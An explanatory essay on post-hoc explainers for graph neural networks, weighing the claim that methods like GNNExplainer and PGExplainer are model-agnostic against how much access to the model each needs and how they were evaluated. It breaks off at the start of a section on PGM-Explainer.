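# Model-agnostic explainers for graph neural networks: the case for generality and its costs

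## What does a post-hoc explainer do to a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions from graphs, usually by passing messages along edges. Banks use GNNs to monitor transactions, and researchers use them to study social networks, molecules and protein interactions. Like most deep networks, GNNs are opaque. They output a label and its probability without showing which part of the graph mattered.

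A post-hoc explainer marks the nodes, edges or features that drove a trained GNN's prediction, without changing the model's weights. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known example and described it as model-agnostic, meaning that it should work on any GNN architecture. Many later explainers are also called model-agnostic.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds; in a social network, they are people and friendships. Each node usually has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's element or a user's interests. For a graph of n nodes with m features each, the GNN receives an n-by-m feature matrix X and an n-by-n adjacency matrix A, which holds a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. An explanation can therefore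 highlight features, parts of the graph's structure, or both.

A GNN consists of layers, and each layer replaces every node's current numbers (its representation, written h) with new ones. Ying and colleagues break a layer into three steps:

1. Message. For each neighbour j of node i, a function computes a message from the two nodes' representations and, if edges come in types, from the type $r_{ij}$ of the edge: $m_{ij} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i, h_j, r_{ij})$.
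2. Aggregate. A second function, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum, merges all the messages arriving at node i into one: $M_i = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}\})$. The order of the neighbours makes no difference.
3. Update. A third function combines the merged message with the node's own previous representation: $h_i' = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i, h_i)$.

Suppose a node holds the number 1, its two neighbours hold 2 and 3, and each message is a copy of the sender's number. If the aggregation sums the messages and the update adds that sum to the node's own number, the node's new value is 1 + (2 + 3) = 6. Real layers also multiply by trained weights and apply a nonlinear function, but they pass values along the same edges.

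After one layer, a node's representation depends on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends this by one step. The network classifies a node from its final representation, so the prediction depends only on the node's computation graph, the part of the input from which messages can reach it in the available number of layers. An explainer therefore only has to search this part of the input. In a two-layer GNN, for example, an edge between two nodes that are both four steps from the target cannot affect the target's label.

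In some tasks, the network labels the whole graph, for instance by predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. It pools all the final node representations into a single vector and classifies that vector. Every node can therefore contribute to the prediction, and the parts responsible for it may lie in separate regions of the graph.

Most GNNs fit this three-step template and differ in how they fill it in. Four architectures recur throughout the literature, and Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, give formulas for all of them:

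- The graph convolutional network (GCN) adds up the representations of a node and its neighbours, scaling each one down according to how many edges the two nodes have.
- GraphSAGE applies one set of weights to the node itself and another to an aggregate of its neighbours, often their mean.
- The graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted sum in which a small trained network computes the weight of each neighbour.
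- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours up without scaling and feeds the sum, together with the node's own representation, through a neural network. This design maximises its ability to tell different graphs apart, as measured against a classical test for whether two graphs are identical.

Seemingly small differences in how layers combine neighbours' features can determine which edges matter. Take a graph in which every node carries the single feature 1. A GraphSAGE layer that averages neighbours' features computes the same value for a node with two neighbours as for a node with twenty, so adding an edge doesn't change its output. A GIN layer sums the features, so its output does change. An explanation therefore applies to one particular trained model, and two models that give the same answers on the same data may need different explanations.

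### What comes out of an explainer

Post-hoc explainers are applied to a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a self-explainable GNN, whose architecture produces an explanation together with each prediction, for example by comparing the input with typical patterns it has learned. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reserves "interpretable" for models that supply their own explanations and "explainable" for black boxes that need a separate method to explain them, but notes that other authors use the two words interchangeably.

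Explanations also differ in scope. An instance-level explanation concerns one prediction. In an example from Ying and colleagues, a GNN predicts that a person in an imagined social network will take up basketball. The explanation is a small part of the network around that person, containing many friends who enjoy ball games, plus the few features that informed the prediction. A model-level explanation describes what the model responds to in general, without reference to any input. XGNN, an early model-level method, trains a generator to build graphs that maximize the predicted probability of a chosen class. Yuan and colleagues point out that the patterns in these graphs may not exist in any real graph. Nearly all explainers called model-agnostic work at the instance level, so from here on "explanation" means an explanation of a single prediction.

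Most instance-level explainers output a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that set how much of each edge, node or feature to keep. Many, called perturbation-based explainers, find the mask by trial and error. Without changing the trained GNN, they propose a mask, apply it to the input graph, run the GNN on the result, check how close the new prediction is to the original, and adjust the mask.

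A soft mask can take any value between zero and one, while a hard mask either keeps an edge or removes it. Soft masks are convenient because ordinary gradient descent can tune them, but they can cause a problem that Yuan and colleagues call "introduced evidence". An edge weighted at 0.4 was not in the original graph, and it may add meaning or noise of its own. Hard masks avoid this problem but are harder to optimise because there is no gradient between keeping an edge and removing it.

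People who read explanations generally want a subgraph, so the explainer's soft edge weights must be converted into a hard selection. One can keep every edge whose weight is above a threshold, or keep the k edges with the highest weights. If four edges have weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two of them and a top-three rule keeps three, so the same explainer output gives different explanation subgraphs. The rest of the graph is the subgraph's complement, and the scores below use both.

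### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose a GNN labels a molecule as mutagenic and the explainer highlights a nitro group, a cluster of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms that chemists associate with mutations. A chemist will find this explanation convincing, but it could be wrong about the model, which may have learned some unrelated pattern in its training data instead.

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect the right explanation to be. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model uses. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a faithful explanation contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour because the model may have learned patterns other than the ones people expected.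 That seems right for auditing a model, though a chemist looking for new hypotheses might reasonably care about plausibility as well as faithfulness.

Plausibility is easy to measure once somebody has written down the expected answer. Longa and colleagues compute the area under the ROC curve between the explainer's soft mask and the expected nodes. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen expected node gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen other node, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

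Faithfulness is harder, because nobody has a list of what the model really used. Researchers estimate it by cutting up the graph and watching the prediction. The standard tools are two fidelity scores, which Yuan and colleagues set out as averages over many predictions and which *Zorro* (2021) writes for a single one. Let f be the probability the GNN assigns to the class it originally predicted, G the full graph and S the explanation subgraph. Then

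$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = f(G) - f(S).$$

Fid+ is how much the predicted probability falls when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. Fid− is how much it falls when only the explanation is kept, so lower is better.

If the GNN gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, 0.85 on the explanation alone, and 0.30 on the rest of the graph, then Fid− = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and Fid+ = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. The explanation alone nearly reproduces the original probability, and removing it lowers that probability sharply. A coarser version of both metrics records only whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, the prediction stays the same on the explanation alone (Fid− = 0) and changes on the rest of the graph (Fid+ = 1).

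An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a molecule has two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic", an explanation that marks only one of them has a Fid− near 0, which is good. Its Fid+ is also near 0, which is poor, because the GNN still predicts "mutagenic" from the other group when the marked one is removed. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes sufficient explanations (Fid− close to 0) from necessary ones (Fid+ close to 1), and combines the two scores in a harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. For the probabilities above, this is 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 0.74.

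Fid− can even be negative, when the explanation alone produces a more confident prediction than the full graph. Both scores also depend on the explanation's size. An explanation consisting of the entire graph tells the reader nothing, yet its Fid− is exactly 0 and, as *Zorro* observes, its Fid+ is the best possible. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. A more fundamental concern is that both scores require running the GNN on graphs with parts removed, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

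### The same names for different scores

Papers define and name these scores differently, so comparing their numbers requires checking the definitions first. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, uses the same two differences but calls them sufficiency (explanation alone) and comprehensiveness (explanation removed), so, oddly, a lower sufficiency score is better. Longa and colleagues keep those names but average each score over a range of thresholds, so that a soft mask doesn't have to be evaluated at a single cut-off. Amara and colleagues report 1 − Fid−, which turns the 0.05 of the example into 0.95. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity+, whereas in *BAGEL* it corresponds to fidelity−.

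Sometimes the procedure differs as well as the name. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as starting from an empty input and adding the highest-scoring features one by one, to see how fast the prediction recovers. *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures changes in the probability of the true label rather than the predicted label used in the formulas above. It also takes absolute values, so a rise of 0.05 counts the same as a fall of 0.05. The choice of label matters when the GNN is wrong, because a score based on the true label then tracks a class the model did not choose and is of little help in understanding the model's prediction.

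### BA-Shapes, a test with a planted answer

To measure plausibility, researchers need graphs for which they know the expected explanation in advance, so they usually build them. The most common such graph is BA-Shapes, which Ying and colleagues introduced along with GNNExplainer. It starts from a base graph of 300 nodes generated by the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, so a few hubs emerge. They then attach 80 "houses" to randomly chosen base nodes. Each house is a motif of five nodes arranged as a square with a triangular roof. Finally, they add random edges as noise, one for every ten nodes in the graph.

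The resulting graph has 700 nodes, and the GNN has to predict which of four classes each one belongs to: top of a house (80 nodes), middle (160), bottom (160), or not in a house (300). In Yuan and colleagues' version, every node has the same features, all ones, so the GNN can only use structure to tell the classes apart. For a node in a house, the expected explanation is that house. The explainer assigns a weight to each edge, and its score depends on how consistently the house's edges rank above the others. In the survey's own test, GNNExplainer reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.88.

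The planted house determines the label, but the GNN may not use the whole house to predict it. Apart from any random edges, a node at the top of a roof has exactly two neighbours, which are joined to each other. A GNN might be able to classify the node from that triangle alone, without using the floor of the house. An explainer that faithfully marked the triangle would then lose points for leaving out the rest. Amara and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. In their experiments on BA-Shapes and its sister datasets, the most accurate explanations came from personalised PageRank, which ranks edges by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, without running the GNN.

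## Why are post-hoc explainers said to work on any model?

The idea of an explainer that works on any model is older than GNN explainers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for it in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, with text and image classifiers in mind. At the time, people who wanted explanations usually chose a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree, a short set of rules or a linear model with few weights. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed leaving the model as it is and studying it from outside, by changing its inputs and watching its predictions, fitting a simple model to those predictions, or both.

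*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) defines a "model-agnostic" method as one that may use a model's inputs and outputs but nothing of its internal structure. Every classifier takes an input and returns an output, so a method that needs nothing else will run on any classifier, though this does not guarantee that its explanations will be correct.

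### The case for keeping explanation and model apart

The main argument is that explaining a model in a separate step lets developers use whichever model predicts best. A model that has to be readable can't be very complex, because people can only take in so many rules or weights. For example, the vocabulary needed to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative is too large for a short set of rules, even before considering how "not" changes the words that follow it.

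Separating the explainer from the model also allows more choice in the explanation. Some users want the evidence for a prediction, while others want the evidence against it or want to know what would have happened if some feature had been different. Users also differ in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. An interpretable model gives everyone the same format, whereas a separate explainer can offer several for the same model. The explainer can also use different features from the model's own. Many text classifiers represent words as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but the explanation can still be in words.

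Switching models also becomes easier. A bank that replaced a GCN with a GAT could keep its explanation tool, and its staff wouldn't have to learn a new format. A bank still choosing between the two could compare their explanations side by side.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate all this with their own method, LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model g that imitates the black box f in the neighbourhood of the input x:

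$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\mathrm{argmin}}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \Pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here G is the family of permitted explanations, such as linear models. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly g approximates f on altered versions of x, with $\Pi_x$ giving more weight to the versions closest to x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. LIME needs no access to the internals of f. To explain a text classifier, for example, it can delete words from the sentence, run the classifier on each shortened version, and fit a linear model with one weight per word.

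Ribeiro and colleagues apply LIME to two classifiers reading the sentence "This is not bad.", a logistic regression on individual words and a recurrent neural network on sentence embeddings. Both explanations are bar charts of word weights, so they are easy to compare. The chart for the neural network gives positive weights to both "not" and "bad", but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only the combination makes the prediction positive. The shared format cannot show that two words matter only together, so a reader who didn't know this might conclude that the network counts "bad" alone as evidence of a positive sentence.

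Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. A flexible model may use a feature differently depending on the other features, so explanations of individual predictions can be inconsistent with one another and are hard to combine into a picture of the whole model. User feedback is easier to incorporate into a model with readable parts. In some domains, law or ethics may require exact explanations, so a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal. They also accept that an interpretable model is preferable when a few carefully engineered features make it as accurate as the black box.

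### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks that last situation is common. In Rudin's experience with tables of meaningful features, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. For example, a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US bail and parole decisions that requires more than 130 factors. It is less clear that this carries over to graphs, where much of the information is in the connections rather than in ready-made columns.

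Rudin argues, independently of that evidence, that any post-hoc explanation separate from the original model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

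*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) formalizes this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation and the model must give different outputs on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model's shortest program couldn't be so much longer. This is a weak guarantee of error, since a single disagreement among billions of inputs would satisfy it.

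The argument that a perfect explanation would be the model itself also applies only to explanations meant to imitate the model, as LIME's are within a neighbourhood. It doesn't show that the masks some GNN explainers output must be wrong. A mask that marks five edges as responsible for one prediction can be right about those edges without reproducing the model's behaviour on any other graph.

Rudin makes another argument, which is harder to answer, that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the linear model imitated COMPAS's outputs well but misdescribed how COMPAS produced them. A mask could mislead in the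 same way, since a subgraph might reproduce a GNN's prediction because of some feature of the cut-down graph that played no part in the original prediction.

### Can one measure the error and live with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues had already given a partial reply. Anyone who can measure an explanation's faithfulness can trade it against simplicity. LIME can add words to an explanation until it imitates the model well enough, or withhold the explanation when no simple one fits. This helps with the 90% problem because users no longer have to treat good and bad explanations alike. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) provides estimators for the faithfulness of black-box explanations and bounds on how many samples they need.

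It helps less with the COMPAS problem. LIME measures faithfulness by how closely the linear model's outputs match those of the model being explained, so a linear model that used race as a stand-in for criminal history could score well. Detecting the substitution would require varying race and criminal history separately, including in combinations that are rare in the data.

Other defenders argue that an explanation can be useful without being exact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) compares post-hoc explanations to the idealised models that scientists use, which are false in known ways but still lead to discoveries. Oh requires users to stay aware of where the explanation departs from the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more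 accurate at identifying lung lesions when the radiologists also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. It acknowledges other experiments in which explanations made such teams less accurate. These are good reasons not to dismiss approximate explanations in general, but better diagnoses don't show that the model relied on the highlighted regions, which is what an auditor needs to know.

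The inherently interpretable models that Rudin prefers are not guaranteed to give faithful explanations either. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) notes that researchers have proposed many supposedly interpretable designs whose explanations later proved unfaithful. Attention weights are the best-known case.

A more recent result bears on the claim that explainers work on "any model". In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what a reader can infer from an explanation. They start with the set of functions the reader thinks the model might be. Seeing the prediction for one input narrows this set, and seeing the explanation may narrow it further. They call an explanation informative if this further narrowing restricts what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs.

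Some explanations give the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each feature changes. This is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because one can bend a function sharply in a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there without changing its predictions on the sampled inputs. If the reader knows that the gradient is bounded and can't change too quickly, the bend has to spread to nearby inputs, so the explanation restricts the predictions there. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features. SHAP becomes informative for decision trees only once their depth is limited.

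The proofs concern tabular data, so they don't settle anything about GNNs. A trained two-layer GNN is also far from an arbitrary function. But the proofs do show a gap in the general argument, because even if an explainer runs on every model, a reader who assumes nothing about the model may learn nothing from the explanation about how the model behaves on other inputs.

### How the argument came to graphs

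Ying and colleagues called GNNExplainer "the first general, model-agnostic approach" to explaining GNN predictions. They didn't reuse an existing method because the available ones had limitations. Simple surrogate models like LIME's couldn't represent relations between nodes. In some tasks an edge matters only if another path completes a cycle with it, and a sum of separate edge effects can't express that, for the same reason that LIME's bar chart couldn't express "not bad". Gradients are unreliable on adjacency matrices, whose entries are 0 or 1. Attention weights exist only in architectures that use attention, and an edge's weight is the same for every node's prediction.

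Their own argument starts from the fact that a node's computation graph contains everything the GNN can use to label it. An explanation therefore only needs to select a small part of that graph and a few of the features, and a mask can do this whatever functions the GNN uses to compute, merge and apply its messages. GNNExplainer learns such a mask for each prediction by gradient descent. Ying and colleagues conclude that it can be applied to:

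- graph convolutional networks and graph attention networks;
- gated graph sequence neural networks, which update each node with a recurrent unit;
- jumping knowledge networks, which combine a node's representations from several layers;
- Graph Networks, a general framework that includes many message-passing designs;
- GNNs with various other ways of aggregating messages;
- line-graph neural networks, which also pass messages between edges;
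- position-aware GNNs, which use a node's distance from selected anchor nodes;
- "many other GNN architectures".

Ying and colleagues promise explanations for any GNN that fits the three steps of message, aggregate and update. This is narrower than the generality Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind, because it would exclude a random forest trained on graph statistics.

### What the computation graph does and doesn't guarantee

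The premise is correct for ordinary message passing, but it only establishes where the explainer should search. It does not guarantee that the same search will work equally well on every architecture.

A GNN's architecture can interfere with the explainer. Suppose a node has two neighbours with the values 2 and 4, and the explainer's mask gives the edge to the second neighbour a weight of 0.5. A GNN that sums the neighbours' values now gets 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 instead of 6. A GNN that averages them got 3 before the mask. It now gets 4/2 = 2 if the programmer divides by the number of neighbours, or 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67 if the programmer divides by the total weight. So the same mask changes the two GNNs' results by different amounts, and for the averaging GNN the amount depends on a programming choice unrelated to the trained weights. Since the explainer learns from how the prediction changes, its search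 may go differently too.

A post-hoc explainer may also miss important edges in a position-aware GNN. If the software computes the distances to the anchor nodes before the explainer applies its mask, masking an edge leaves those distances unchanged, even if the edge lies on the shortest path.

The mathematics of GNNExplainer doesn't guarantee that it finds good explanations. Ying and colleagues assume convexity to derive the quantity it minimises, but they say that this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks in practice. They rely instead on experiments in which the method often reached good explanations. This is a reasonable justification, but it makes the claim of generality only as strong as the range of models tested.

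### One GNN per dataset

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and three similar node-classification datasets. BA-Community consists of two joined BA-Shapes graphs with node features added. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node cycles attached, and Tree-Grid has three-by-three grids instead of cycles. Ying and colleagues also showed example explanations from two real datasets, one of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations and the other of 2,000 Reddit discussion threads.

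One baseline ranked edges by gradients, and the other by the attention weights of a GAT. On the four synthetic datasets, where the planted motif served as the correct answer, GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate than the baselines on average and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset.

The largest reported gain, 43.0%, was presumably measured against attention rather than gradients. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) lists Tree-Grid scores of 0.875 for GNNExplainer and 0.667 for the gradient baseline, a relative gain of 31%. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, the gain over gradients is only about 5%. For 0.875 to be a 43.0% gain, the baseline must have scored about 0.61. The attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, so if the comparison was with attention, it was between explanations of two different models, and some of the gain could reflect how the models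 differ.

GNNExplainer's advantage over gradients also seems fragile. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020), which introduces a competing method, reports edge accuracy on noisy versions of the four datasets. GNNExplainer scores 0.759 on Tree-Cycles and 0.728 on Tree-Grid, while gradients score 0.802 and 0.746. On the other two datasets, the two methods score within 0.01 of each other.

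These experiments do not test whether GNNExplainer works across architectures. Ying and colleagues list "Can it explain predictions made by different GNNs?" among their experimental questions, but they trained only one GNN per dataset for GNNExplainer to explain. They trained the GAT only to supply the attention baseline. To support generality across architectures, they would have needed to change the GNN while keeping the dataset fixed. The experiments do support generality across tasks, since GNNExplainer handled both node and graph classification with the same regularisation settings.

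### What the NeurIPS reviewers asked

One of the four reviewers whose comments NeurIPS published on the paper by Ying and colleagues asked to see different GNNs trained on the same dataset, to find out whether GNNExplainer would capture their different characteristics. The reviewer also questioned whether a method that "can be applied" to another model "will be accurate" for it, and asked whether the "exact same objective will still be able to lead to accurate explanations" or would need changing. Two other reviewers repeated the description "model-agnostic" without challenging it.

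GNNExplainer limits the size of an explanation and favours connected subgraphs. The same reviewer worried that, with a small enough limit, these constraints might make it return little more than the target node's immediate neighbours, even for a GNN designed to use information from further away. Another reviewer pointed out that the method treats edges as independent, which is a problem when a prediction depends on either one pair of edges or another.

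The constraints are a serious concern for the experiments. On the synthetic datasets, Ying and colleagues set the size limit to the size of the planted motif. They also kept only the connected piece containing the target node, because they knew the motifs were all connected. These choices affect the extracted subgraphs more than the accuracy scores, which use the edge weights directly. For molecules, they kept the largest connected piece. If a GNN relied on two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, the final explanation could show both only by including a path between them. A GNN that needed just one group might get the same explanation, and a user comparing the two models would miss the difference.

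The claim of generality spread faster than the evidence for it. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) described GNNExplainer as the first general model-agnostic approach and presented their own method, PGExplainer, as suitable for "all kinds of GNNs". They reused the four synthetic datasets and again trained one GNN for the post-hoc explainers, plus a separate attention model. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of drug-discovery methods, still describes GNNExplainer the same way and lists being model-agnostic among its strengths. As Longa and colleagues point out, several early benchmarks of explainers also used a single architecture, and the survey by Yuan and colleagues tested only a simple GCN.

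## What access to the model does each explainer need?

Carrillo and colleagues define a model-agnostic explainer strictly, as one that may use only a model's inputs and outputs. *Graph Learning* (2025) applies a similar standard to graphs, describing post-hoc explanation as performed by a model-agnostic explainer that, by default, has no access to the target model's parameters.

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer need more than the GNN's predictions. Both compute gradients through the trained GNN, and PGExplainer also uses its internal node representations. PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX come much closer to treating the GNN as a black box, because they only run it on altered graphs and record its predictions. This difference matters to anyone explaining a model they don't control. For example, a bank that rents a fraud detector through a web interface can send it graphs and collect the predictions,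 but it can't compute gradients.

### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that shares the most information with the GNN's prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

MI stands for mutual information and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the GNN gives two classes probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit; at 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.47 bits. The first term, H(Y), is constant because the trained GNN doesn't change. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, or finding a small subgraph on which the GNN's prediction is as certain as possible.

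Minimizing entropy can favor a subgraph that makes the GNN predict a different class. A subgraph on which the GNN gives a different class a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so it would beat one on which the GNN gives the originally predicted class a probability of 0.90. For users who want to know why the model predicted a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with a cross-entropy, −log P(y), where y is the predicted class. With natural logarithms, this loss is about 0.11 when the GNN gives y a probability of 0.90 and 3.0 when it gives y only 0.05.

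Trying every subgraph would take too long, because a graph with M edges has 2^M subsets of edges, which is more than a million for 20 edges. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and treats the weight as the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. It also assumes the edges are independent, so 20 weights determine the probability of each of those million subgraphs. One of the NeurIPS reviewers objected to this independence assumption.

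In principle, the explainer should now draw many random subgraphs, run the GNN on each and average the losses. Ying and colleagues run the GNN once on the average graph instead, in which every edge carries its own probability as a weight. This is the step that relies on the convexity assumption, which real GNNs don't satisfy. The problem becomes

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\; X = X_c\big).$$

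Here Φ is the trained GNN, and $A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the computation graph. M holds one adjustable number per edge, the sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

Gradient descent then adjusts M. Suppose a GNN sums the values of a node's neighbours and applies a sigmoid to get the probability of the predicted class. The node has one neighbour, with the value 2, and the edge starts at M = 0, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The sum is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. The derivative of the loss with respect to M is about −0.13, so raising M lowers the loss. With a step size of 1, M rises to 0.13, which raises the edge's weight to 0.53 and the probability to 0.74.

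Even this small step requires the GNN's weights and code, not just its inputs and outputs, because the explainer has to backpropagate through the GNN to obtain the −0.13. It also has to run the GNN on a graph that contains an edge with weight 0.5.

The full graph already produces the original prediction, so without a further penalty the mask could keep nearly all of it. Ying and colleagues therefore add the sum of the mask's entries to the loss, which penalises large explanations. They also add the entropy of each weight, which is 0.69 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.06 for a weight of 0.99, so the weights move towards 0 or 1. The version in the Deep Graph Library (DGL), a software library for GNNs, by default multiplies the size penalty by 0.005 and the entropy penalty by 1, and runs 100 rounds of gradient descent. GNNExplainer then drops the edges with low weights and returns the rest.

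A second mask, F, covers the node features. Setting a hidden feature to zero would be the obvious approach, but it fails when the feature is already zero. If a bank's GNN relies on a customer having no missed payments, zeroing that feature changes nothing, and the feature looks unimportant. GNNExplainer instead replaces hidden values with random values Z drawn from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

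The feature mask F keeps a feature's original value where F is 1 and replaces it with a random value where F is 0. Learning the mask also requires gradients, but the model doesn't have to accept fractional edge weights.

### Fractional edges in current software

Vu and Thai (2020) object in *PGM-Explainer* that most GNN libraries couldn't run a model on a fractional adjacency matrix. They say that PyTorch and DGL, for example, used the matrix to compute a discrete sum over neighbours. If so, GNNExplainer could not have run on many ordinary models without changes to their code.

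Current libraries have ways around this. PyTorch Geometric, another widely used library, builds its GNN layers on a shared class called MessagePassing. When a user asks for an explanation, this class computes each message as usual, then multiplies it by the edge's mask weight before aggregating the messages, so the user doesn't have to rewrite the model.

However, scaling messages isn't the same as changing the adjacency matrix, so a mask weight of 0 doesn't always show what the model would have predicted without the edge. In the earlier example of a GNN that averages the values 2 and 4, deleting the second edge gives 2, but a mask weight of 0 gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1, because the layer still divides by two. Attention layers have a similar problem. If a GAT gives two neighbours attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, deleting the first edge raises the other weight to 1, whereas masking the first message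 leaves it at 0.3.

The method also depends on how the developer wrote the model. PyTorch Geometric 2.6.1 attaches masks only to layers that belong to the MessagePassing class. A layer written from scratch as a matrix multiplication gets no mask, so the explainer can't assess the edges that layer uses. The library also doesn't support these explanations for models compiled with TorchScript, a format for running models outside Python.

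According to DGL's documentation, its GNNExplainer needs a model that accepts edge weights as an optional input and multiplies the messages by them. A user whose trained model lacks this input has to edit the model's code first, but doesn't have to retrain it.

Vu and Thai's objection is therefore much weaker now for models that use standard layers, if the user has the source code and trained weights. It still holds for someone who can only send the model ordinary graphs.

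### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo and colleagues designed PGExplainer to learn from many predictions and then explain new ones, so it trains a single neural network to score the edges for all of them.

They split the target model into an encoder, which computes the final representation of each node (its embedding, z), and a classifier, which turns the embeddings into a prediction. To explain the label of node v, PGExplainer scores the edge between nodes i and j as

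$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v]),$$

where MLP is an ordinary neural network and the brackets join the three embeddings into one list. The embedding of v is there because an edge can matter for one node's label and be irrelevant to another's. For graph classification, where there is no target node, the network takes only the embeddings of i and j.

A sigmoid turns each score into the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation. A score of 2, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. During training, PGExplainer draws random subgraphs from these probabilities and runs the GNN on them. Flipping a weighted coin for each edge would block the gradient, so Luo and colleagues use a smooth substitute:

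$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how close the edge's weight is to a binary (0 or 1) draw. With a score of 2 and ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.45 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly every weight is close to 0 or 1, and an edge with a score of 2 is kept in about 88% of draws.

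During training, PGExplainer uses cross-entropy to compare the GNN's prediction on each sampled graph with the original prediction. It then sends the gradient back through the GNN and into the edge-scoring network. Training therefore needs everything GNNExplainer needs for its edge mask, plus the node embeddings. To explain a new graph after training, PGExplainer only passes the graph's node embeddings through the edge-scoring network, with no gradients or fractional edges. A company that owns a GNN could train the explainer itself and let customers generate explanations, provided its service returned embeddings.

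Relying on embeddings weakens one of the advantages Ribeiro and colleagues claimed for model-agnostic explanation. If a bank replaces its GCN with a GAT, the entries of the new embeddings mean something different. The bank can keep the format of its explanations, but it has to retrain the explainer.

### PGM-Explainer

Vu and Thai's explainer may query the GNN any number of times, but it may not use backpropagation or anything else that requires access to the model's parameters.

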